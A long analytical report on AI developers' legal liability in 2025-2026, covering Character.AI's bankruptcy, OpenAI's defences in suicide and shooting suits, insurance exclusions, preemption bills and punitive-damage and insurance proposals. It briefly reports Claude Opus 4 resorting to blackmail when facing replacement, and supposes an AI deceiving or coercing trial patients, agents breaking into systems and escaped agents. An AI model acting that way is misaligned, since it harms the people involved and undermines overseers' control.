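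Character.AI listed possible litigation costs and its dealings with regulators among the causes of its bankruptcy, according to court filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). But it would probably have been in trouble without them. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The Bot Mutiny article takes these figures from Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), which drew them from the chief executive's declaration.

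A newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's platform, brand and models at the auction in December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at more than $32 million, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of it was cash. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims that Character.ai holds. A judge was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

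The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the court agrees, a family with an old injury claim generally cannot pursue the buyer and has to seek a share of what remains of the sale proceeds. If $40 million remained after paying bankruptcy costs and priority creditors, and the company owed $50 million in ordinary debts and another $50 million in injury claims, every claimant would receive 40 cents on the dollar. Insurance might add something, and a court could refuse to protect the buyer from some claims, as happened with General Motors.

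State officials have so far won more protection for users' privacy than for their compensation. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of users' chats. They said 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million American accounts belonged to minors. The winning bid excludes all minors' accounts and data.

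Character.AI had made the most drastic change of any developer by ending open-ended chat for minors, although the judgment-proof model predicts that a company this close to failure would take too little care. Damages could at most bankrupt the company, so the threat of new laws, which could close the business, may better explain the change.

Google's presence as a defendant made the biggest difference to who could pay. It gave the families who settled in January a second defendant with ample money, although the terms are secret and Google's share of the settlement is unknown. Someone injured by the platform long after its founders returned to Google would find it harder to blame Google, and might have a claim only against a company that has sold everything it owned.

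## AI, 2023 to 2026: how developers limit what they would have to pay

Character.AI had little money left to pay injured users. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could pay large judgments, so they have more to gain from avoiding them in court, limiting them by contract or asking legislators to block them. All of this is legal insulation, but some of it is reasonable, because a company that did not cause a death should be able to prove that it didn't.

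### Blaming the user

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, according to Carrier Management (2025). It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI argued that if ChatGPT did contribute, the cause was Adam's own "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of it, as Booth reported in *USA* (2025). OpenAI's terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on the chatbot as their only source of facts.

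The argument about causation is the most legitimate of these, since Adam might have died even without ChatGPT. The 100 referrals are more ambiguous. They show that the safeguards worked many times, but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

The misuse argument resembles the one General Motors used to win *Evans*, that colliding was not part of a car's intended purpose. Courts came to reject that argument because carmakers could foresee collisions. OpenAI would have trouble persuading a jury that it could not foresee such use, because a month before making its argument it had published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

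A jury could still divide the blame between the company and the user, as California has allowed in product cases since *Daly*. If a jury values a family's loss at $10 million and holds the user 70% responsible, the company pays $3 million. A company that expects every jury to do the same would save only $3 million by adding a safeguard that prevents $10 million of harm. Dividing the blame makes some sense for drivers, who may take more care if carelessness costs them money, but it is hard to believe that a suicidal teenager would respond to that incentive.

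The terms of use probably help OpenAI more as evidence of a warning than as a contract. A minor can usually cancel a contract, and Adam's parents were suing over their own loss as well as his. American courts have also been unwilling to let a standard form rule out claims for physical injury since *Henningsen*, in which Chrysler tried to use a warranty to do so.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that it had to respond to the allegations and that the complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal to protect his privacy. The family then chose to keep only part of them sealed.

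Defendants can use discovery too. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial. The request could have had a proper purpose, since friends might know about other causes of his death. But a grieving family that expects such questions may decide not to sue, and R.J. Reynolds had won many cases by making them exhausting to pursue. In December 2025, OpenAI said it would seek only relevant information.

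### Whether a developer must warn anyone

People hurt by a ChatGPT user never agreed to OpenAI's terms and did not misuse ChatGPT, so OpenAI uses a different argument against them. It says it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

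American law generally doesn't require anyone to protect strangers from a third person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later did. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the person in danger. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, far more than the few dozen patients a therapist knows well.

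Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning a shooting. Software that correctly flags 90 of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would flag about 100,000 harmless people. If the company reported every case to the police, the police would get more than 1,000 false reports for each real one, and officers would visit some innocent users. Human reviewers could remove many of the mistakes, but they would have to read a large number of private conversations.

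This is a good argument against a broad duty to report users. It doesn't excuse a developer whose chatbot helps somebody plan an attack, because the developer can train the chatbot to refuse without identifying anyone.

The less a company looks for harm, the more credibly it can also claim that it "could not have known". The Raines' lawyers could count flagged messages only because OpenAI had scanned for self-harm, and a company that scanned nothing would have no flags to explain. Courts can reduce this incentive not to look by asking what a careful developer would have looked for, but the plaintiff then has to prove what a search would have found.

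A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system acted autonomously. That could matter if somebody sues over escaped agents. The company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or shares the blame with others.

### Speech, services and products

OpenAI has also raised a free speech defence in the Florida State litigation. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes the response of a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the judge in the Character.AI case had rejected the same defence. That ruling, by Judge Conway, was preliminary,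 so the question is still open.

The free speech defence is closely connected with the claim that ChatGPT is not a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, reasoning that authors would otherwise be afraid to write about anything risky. The judges contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. They added that software might also be a product if it fails to do what its designers intended.

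A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart. If it wrongly describes a mushroom as safe, *Winter* favours the developer. If it skips an age check or encourages a child to keep talking at 3 a.m., the complaint is about a design choice that expresses no idea. Conway divided Garcia's claims roughly this way. Other cases are harder to classify because developers change a chatbot's words by changing its design. For example, training a model to flatter people less is a design decision, but it affects almost every sentence the model writes.

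OpenAI has also invoked Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from suits over what other people post. The law is a poor fit for chatbots because they write their own replies.

Plaintiffs could still sue for negligence if a court ruled that ChatGPT is a service, but a ruling that its replies are protected speech could end many suits, no matter how careless OpenAI had been.

### Terms of use and business contracts

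Consumers accept limits on their rights when they sign up. OpenAI's 2025 terms capped what it would owe a user at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid over the previous year. They also required arbitration for most disputes unless the user opted out within 30 days. An arbitrator decides a case privately, without a jury and usually with less discovery. Anthropic's consumer terms at that time had a similar cap but sent disputes to California courts.

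Arbitration is a sensible way to settle a dispute over a $20 refund, but arbitrating a serious injury claim is bad for other users because the company's documents are much less likely to become public. The Pinto recall and the discovery of General Motors' altered ignition switch both depended on information that plaintiffs' lawyers had found and were free to share.

A Texas mother told a Senate committee in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration, arguing that her son had accepted, at 15, terms that limited its liability to $100. The company denied offering her $100 or claiming that its liability was limited to that amount. Arbitration clauses don't always work. Microsoft failed to move ChatGPT users' antitrust claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, though nobody in that case had suffered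 an injury.

Contracts with businesses can increase what a developer would have to pay as well as limit it. From 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offered many business customers indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal losses, against copyright suits over what their models produced. Anthropic discloses in its share prospectus that some of its indemnities have no cap, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, and its insurance did not cover the full amount.

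Customers wanted protection from copyright suits before they would buy, and developers knew more than customers did about the training data. For other harms, the customer often indemnifies the developer instead. OpenAI's 2023 business terms required customers to cover claims arising from the applications they built.

Suppose a software firm uses a developer's model to build a chatbot that advises hospital patients. The chatbot tells a man having a heart attack to wait, which does $5 million of harm. The firm has promised to cover claims against the hospital and the developer, but it has only $1 million and no insurance for such claims. The developer's liability to the firm is capped at a year's fees, which are $200,000.

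| Who bears the $5 million | Patient wins against the hospital | Patient wins against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $0.2m | $4.0m |
| Software firm | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Hospital | $3.8m | $0 |

The patient signed none of these contracts, so they don't limit what he can recover. They determine how the companies split the bill afterwards, and the firm can keep its promises only as far as its assets allow. If the patient can sue only the hospital, the developer loses very little.

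One argument for that result is that the hospital chose to use a chatbot for medical advice and could have had nurses check its replies, while the developer may not have known about the hospital. But the hospital cannot retrain the model. If the same fault harms patients at 50 hospitals, the developer could prevent all the harm with one change, yet the contracts give it little financial reason to look for the fault.

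### Insurers exclude AI

The software firm's lack of insurance is becoming more realistic. Most older business policies did not mention AI, so a customer could argue that they covered it. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, describes the exclusions that insurers are now adding. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In late 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims.

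Besides avoiding a new kind of claim, insurers have reason to exclude AI because thousands of businesses may use the same model, and a single fault could produce claims from all of them at once. By contrast, a fire at one factory doesn't make a fire at another more likely. Insurance Journal reported that the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned in October 2026 that exclusions could create uncertainty. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to build up an AI insurance market.

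Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, on October 26, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company warns in the filing that one insurer, or the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Insurance for its directors and officers is also getting more expensive, according to Sellers.

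A developer without enough insurance has to pay claims from its own money, which is called self-insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' funds for this. Anthropic can afford to cover ordinary claims itself, since it had $131 billion on hand according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

For claims of that size, self-insurance is good for safety, because the developer keeps all the money it saves by preventing accidents, whether or not an insurer notices its precautions. The exclusions do more harm among small firms that build on the models. These firms cannot self-insure, so their customers or victims bear the loss.

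Self-insurance fails when a catastrophe does more harm than the developer can pay for. Suppose a developer could pay at most $200 billion and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $200 million. It would reject a precaution that eliminated the risk for $300 million a year, even though the benefit to society would be almost seven times the cost. Anthropic described the conditions for this problem unusually plainly in its warning about insurers.

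### Shields, preemption and exemptions

The most direct way to avoid liability is a statute that blocks lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one, the RISE Act, in June 2025. If a doctor or lawyer used an AI system to serve a client and the client was hurt, the client could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless or worse. The bill would protect developers from ordinary negligence and product liability suits, including one like the hospital example, but they would have to publish how they had designed and tested the system.

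In April 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, and that Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have protected developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters that caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. They would have had to publish safety reports and would have remained liable for intentional or reckless conduct. A family like the Raines could still have sued, because a single death fell below the threshold. The bill would have removed liability for carelessness only where the harm was greatest. Its supporters could answer that liability deters such harm poorly, and that a report published in advance might help prevent it.

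Other proposals would stop states from acting. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to prevent states from penalizing developers for other people's crimes involving their models. If Congress did so and courts treated damages as a penalty, the Florida State suits could fail.

A narrower draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave laws on their use and deployment alone, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and could owe up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements.

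Negligence and product liability law apply to everyone, so on a natural reading they do not "specifically" regulate AI development. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). It held that a federal ban on state laws and regulations about boat equipment did not stop the family of a woman killed by a boat's propeller from suing. But a developer could argue that a verdict about how it trained a model regulates development in practice. If courts agreed, a claim about missing parental controls would be less likely to be blocked than one about training GPT-4o on users' approval.

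Congress could make the point clearer by expressly preserving state lawsuits, as it did for cars in 1966, but the air-bag claims in *Geier* failed despite that provision.

Developers have a reasonable argument for a single national standard, because they cannot easily train a different model for each state. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. The Alliance for Secure AI, which later joined the suit against five developers, thought the draft's protections were too weak to justify overriding state laws.

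Anthropic has asked for more regulation. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company's draft bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators. The bill would also let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic also told California's governor that officials should be able to ask courts to stop the release of risky models (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI*). Ghaffary mentions no limit on lawsuits, but rules like these could still help a developer in court, since it would cite its compliance as proof of reasonable care.

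McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that companies also try to narrow state chatbot laws by seeking wording that exempts some of their key products. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots exempts customer-service bots, many video-game characters and some voice-controlled speakers. But the law's duties are in addition to those under other laws, so someone hurt by an exempt product can still sue for negligence.

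The exemption makes that suit harder to win, because a plaintiff who can show that a company broke a safety statute may not need to prove separately that it was careless. There are good reasons to exempt a bot that only tracks parcels, but the reasons for exempting a general assistant that teenagers also use as a companion are much weaker.

### Fear of discovery

Developers have reason to worry that what they write will be used against them. In *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, Lucas (2026) predicts that lawyers will cite the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from Anthropic's prospectus against the company. The nonprofits represented by Platkin LLP already rely on AI leaders' public warnings. A company lawyer who has read about the *Anderson* verdict could reasonably advise engineers to write less.

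There is no direct public evidence that a lawyer at a leading AI developer has stopped a safety test or had its results rewritten to avoid lawsuits. This is only weakly reassuring, because the cigarette companies' papers took about 40 years to come out and the main suits against AI developers are less than three years old.

The closest evidence comes from Meta, which develops AI but was in court over social media. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use attorney–client privilege to withhold certain messages about research on teenagers. Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit some findings, and she concluded that the lawyers were trying to reduce the company's liability. Meta called the discussions routine and said it had not destroyed any research. It settled with the states in August 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix suggest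 that the settlement may have encouraged attorneys general to sue OpenAI.

Developers have also published a good deal of information that hurts them. OpenAI published its admissions about long conversations and suicidal users while the Raines were suing it. Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model had often resorted to blackmail in a test where it faced replacement. Fear of discovery has not stopped these companies from publishing such information, but outsiders can count only the admissions that developers chose or were legally required to make. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

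Redactions are similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic removed passages from a 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage its work, but let METR, an outside evaluator, read the full text. A developer may have to hide details that would help hackers or rivals, and an evaluator who has read the full text can judge better than the public whether that is the real reason. California's complaint that OpenAI gave investigators redacted messages is more troubling, because the state was acting as a law enforcer.

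The prospectus was subject to a different legal pressure, because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk when it sells shares. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to mention even human extinction, which Nolan (2026) covers in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also makes the company candid about what shareholders could lose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company tells the public little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. Fear of lawsuits would explain this, but a wish to attract investors would explain it equally well.

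Some of the legal protection in the prospectus should help safety. Anthropic warns that it may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, and that it could lose business as a result. Shareholders who later complain about a delay will have bought their shares knowing this could happen. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people it affects alongside shareholders' profits. The warning and this duty both make it easier for managers to defend an expensive precaution.

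Many people would want their chat logs deleted, but deletion can also protect a developer by removing evidence against it. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would normally have erased. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users, and its duty to keep new chats ended that September. A transcript may be the only proof of what a chatbot told someone before they died, and engineers need it to find out what went wrong.

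## Proposals to make liability buy safer AI

### Charging small accidents for large ones

Ordinary damages give a developer too little reason to prevent a disaster it could never pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts make developers pay for that risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse.

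His example, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some, and they fall ill. They can sue for their illness. But a system that deceives people to finish a task might have caused a catastrophe in another job. Each victim's share S of the punitive damages would be:

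S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that no lawsuit could compensate. CP is this plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer expects to cause. EP measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when precautions reduce accidents like the plaintiff's. It is 1 if precautions that halve such accidents also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average EP across all compensable accidents.

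The previous section's developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm and could pay only $200 billion, so N is 0.1% of the remaining $1.8 trillion, or $1.8 billion a year. Suppose its agents also break into other companies' systems about nine times a year, doing $10 million of harm each time. If every break-in is equally closely related to the catastrophic risk, each victim receives $10 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

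| What the precaution does | Yearly cost | Saving under ordinary damages | Saving under Weil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the catastrophic risk but not the break-ins | $300m | $200m | $2.0bn |
| Prevents eight of nine break-ins but not the catastrophe | $100m | $80m | $80m |
| Prevents every break-in but not the catastrophe | $150m | $90m | $1.89bn |

Under Weil's formula, the developer buys the precaution that removes the catastrophic risk, though it would otherwise reject that precaution. Preventing most of the break-ins does not reduce the punitive damages, because the developer would owe the full $1.8 billion for the one that remains. But if it prevents all of them, nobody has grounds to sue, so the developer would spend $150 million to stop the break-ins even though the catastrophic risk they warn of remains.

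Weil acknowledges this problem in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would give heavy weight to EP, so that developers face little extra liability for accidents they can prevent without reducing the catastrophic risk. He also accepts that the proposal would work poorly if developers expect few near misses.

Weil would combine the punitive damages with strict liability. Under negligence, a plaintiff has to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and courts don't count "not building the system" as one. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI with blasting or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also describes strict liability as a workable option for AI.

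### Proof, fairness and over-deterrence

A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Weil suggests basing the estimate on tests of the model. If one set of tests gives a 10% chance that a model is capable of causing a particular disaster, and another gives a 1% chance that a capable model would do so, the risk is 0.1%. But using test results this way would give developers one more reason not to run such tests unless the law required them to.

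In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Weil argued that juries need only be roughly right on average, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay. This holds if juries' errors are random, but not if they consistently err in one direction. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a study by Best and Donohue of states where a victim who is mostly to blame recovers nothing. Juries there were less likely to find the victim more than half to blame than juries in states without this rule. This suggests that jurors sometimes adjust their findings to reach a result they consider fair, and Weil's formula would give them several more numbers to adjust. The same paper cites research by Hans that found no support for the simple theory that jurors punish companies for being rich.

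The proposal would also give $210 million to someone who lost $10 million, mostly for a disaster that did not happen. A legislature could send the extra money to a public fund, but the Constitution is a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation are acceptable, and this one would be 20 times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it also barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Cristian Trout, who studies AI insurance, raised the constitutional objection in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). He also doubted that courts could find suitable smaller accidents or that developers would learn much from such an indirect signal. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his plan, since punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, but a statute cannot remove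 a constitutional limit.

The amounts could become enormous. At $10 million per life, killing eight billion people would do $80 quadrillion of harm, even without counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would cost a developer $80 billion. If a jury put the chance at one in 100,000, the bill would be $800 billion, and the developer would again be unable to pay. Developers receive only part of the benefit when, for example, their models help cure a disease, so charging them for all the harm could stop some worthwhile projects. Weil does intend to slow developers down. He would want a company that saw a one-in-a-million risk of extinction to wait for better safety tools.

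### Whether it matters which company pays

A victim might sue the developer, the firm that adapted its AI or the business that used it. A formal model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) suggests that the choice may matter less than it seems. In the model, a developer rents its AI to competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots, and both the developer and the firms can pay for safety training. Accident costs are proportional to 1/n^β, where n is the effective amount of training data. If β is 0.5, halving those costs takes four times as much data.

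The developer may invest too little in safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. Suppose $30 million of training would save customers $50 million in claims, and the developer could recover half of that saving through higher fees. It would spend $30 million to gain $25 million, so it doesn't do the training. If the developer were liable instead, it would save the $50 million itself, but customers could bargain for lower fees and capture half of the saving. Tsoy finds that the two cases are similar. A minimum safety standard does increase investment, although a strict one may drive the developer out of the market.

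The model excludes catastrophes and bankruptcies, and it covers only harms that cost the firms money. When an AI agent attacks a stranger, the companies save nothing by preventing the harm unless one of them has to pay for it, so they have nothing to bargain over.

### When insurers inspect and when they exclude

Weil also favours making developers buy insurance, which would bring in a more cautious decision-maker. A chief executive who thinks the company's model is safe would still have to persuade an insurer.

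AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the example of car insurers, which fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety to rate how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. The insurers want accurate ratings because they also pay for the crashes. An auditor hired by an AI developer has more reason to please its client. But AI insurers have no catastrophes to study in the way that car insurers can study millions of crashes.

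In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) describes insurers' record on safety as mixed. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and funded research, but others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information.

An insurer gains from inspecting a customer if the customer controls the hazard and the insurer can see which precautions the customer takes. Both conditions held for fuel tanks. A shop that uses someone else's chatbot does not meet the first, because it cannot retrain the model.

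Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 such shops, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. Expected claims are $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will almost always fall between $70 million and $130 million. If every loss comes from a fault in the same model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) concludes that customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. The insurer cannot reduce the risk by inspecting shops either, so it excludes AI from coverage.

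Inspecting the developer is more promising because it can lead to changes in the model. But if several insurers compete, each has little reason to fund research that the others can use. Insurers also cannot cover very large losses. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage, 1% of a $2 trillion catastrophe.

Trout expects compulsory insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish developers for ordinary faults. He proposes requiring developers to insure only against catastrophes, preferably with a single specialized insurer. Developers could not use "pure captives", which are insurers that cover only their owner, because a developer would then be inspecting itself.

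### An insurer owned by the developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose a mutual insurer owned by its customers, the leading AI developers. The developers would share losses, enforce safety standards, review one another's incidents and fund research together. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the market growing.

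If five developers owned the mutual equally and one caused a $20 billion loss, each would pay $4 billion. The other four would have a strong reason to inspect the fifth, and enough expertise to do it well. But the fifth would pay $4 billion instead of the full $20 billion, and would keep any profit from taking the risk, so it would have less reason to avoid accidents. The mutual improves safety only if its inspections and risk-based premiums outweigh that weaker incentive. Members might also inspect each other too leniently or write standards that keep out new competitors.

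Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar idea, shared residual liability, in which other developers would pay any damages a bankrupt developer could not. As with Superfund's joint and several liability, each company would have a reason to care how its rivals behave. The riskiest company would still lose no more than its own assets, so the plan depends on the others being able to restrain it.

For losses too large for insurers, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors extra interest but lose them their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout's 2024 paper proposes making the government the insurer of last resort, charging developers fees and spending them on safety research. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public covering the losses while companies keep the profits.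 The state petrol-tank funds, with their flat fees, had this weakness. To improve pricing, Carpenter's *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026) proposes that the federal government require insurers to price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. This would produce useful estimates, though nobody could check them against past losses.

### The EU's new product law

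The European Union has already revised its Product Liability Directive. The new version covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't use the new directive against a private company until the national law changes.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is only a service would fail under it. The victim doesn't have to prove negligence, but must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or causation when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably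 right. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

These rules matter more in Europe than they would in America, where plaintiffs already have broad discovery. They also mean that companies gain less from not knowing about defects. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, unless a country has removed this defence. Showing that the company itself did not know is not enough. Developers remain liable for defects that their later updates introduce.

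The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm and some losses of property and data. Only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it after an attack by escaped agents.

### The drafts in Congress

American proposals are less settled. The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models.

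Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, from October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers for harm done by AI agents, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Polinsky and Shavell found the case for liability stronger when the victims are strangers. Trahan's earlier draft with Jay Obernolte, which would override some state AI laws, includes provisions on audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

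In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill for the most advanced models. The bill would give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block an unsafe model, subject to appeal in court, and the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

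A duty of care helps an injured person only if she can sue over a breach. If only federal officials could enforce the duty and the bill blocked state claims, developers could face less pressure from liability than they do now. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a different draft, the Trump America AI Act, which would create a duty of care but let states give people greater protection.

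### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. According to PYMNTS, to qualify under the RISE Act, developers must publish key design specifications and a model card, which summarizes how a model works and performs. These documents could help a doctor avoid an unsuitable model, but publishing them does not make the model safer.

Suppose a developer expects $40 million in claims a year and makes a $10 million change to its model that prevents $25 million of them. If the developer can then get complete immunity by spending $1 million on paperwork, the change no longer saves it any money, and it has no financial reason to keep paying for the change. If immunity also requires passing an outside test that only the improved model can pass, the developer spends $11 million to avoid $40 million in claims, and users get the safer model.

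Whether this makes AI safer therefore depends on the test. Cigarette makers used vents to improve their tar ratings without making smoking safer, and AI developers could similarly train models to do well on known test questions. Tests also become outdated. Lawfare gives the example of a rule requiring audits only for models above a certain size, which would miss smaller models that later become dangerous. Legislators could reduce these problems by treating a pass as evidence of reasonable care instead of granting immunity, or by denying protection to a company that knew of a danger the test missed.

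### What developers say they want

In 2023, Sam Altman told senators that Section 230 was not the right framework for AI and that the industry needed a new one. OpenAI has since invoked Section 230 in court and supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for disasters. Google told the White House in 2025 that developers should not be responsible for misuse because they often cannot see or control how customers use their models, but that argument does not cover faults that only the developer can fix.

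Anthropic's emphasis has changed. In 2024, it urged California legislators to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing detailed rules beforehand. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, all of which apply before anyone is hurt:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators with access like that of employees
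- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- controls on the pace of frontier development

None of the five determines who pays for harm. Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following them voluntarily, which is better evidence of commitment than a statement alone. But the company's draft bill was criticized because it would override state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill might be no better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

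### The case for regulating first

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators are ready. Lawsuits are slow and poorly suited to catastrophes. As Trout, Kvist and Dattani point out, most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

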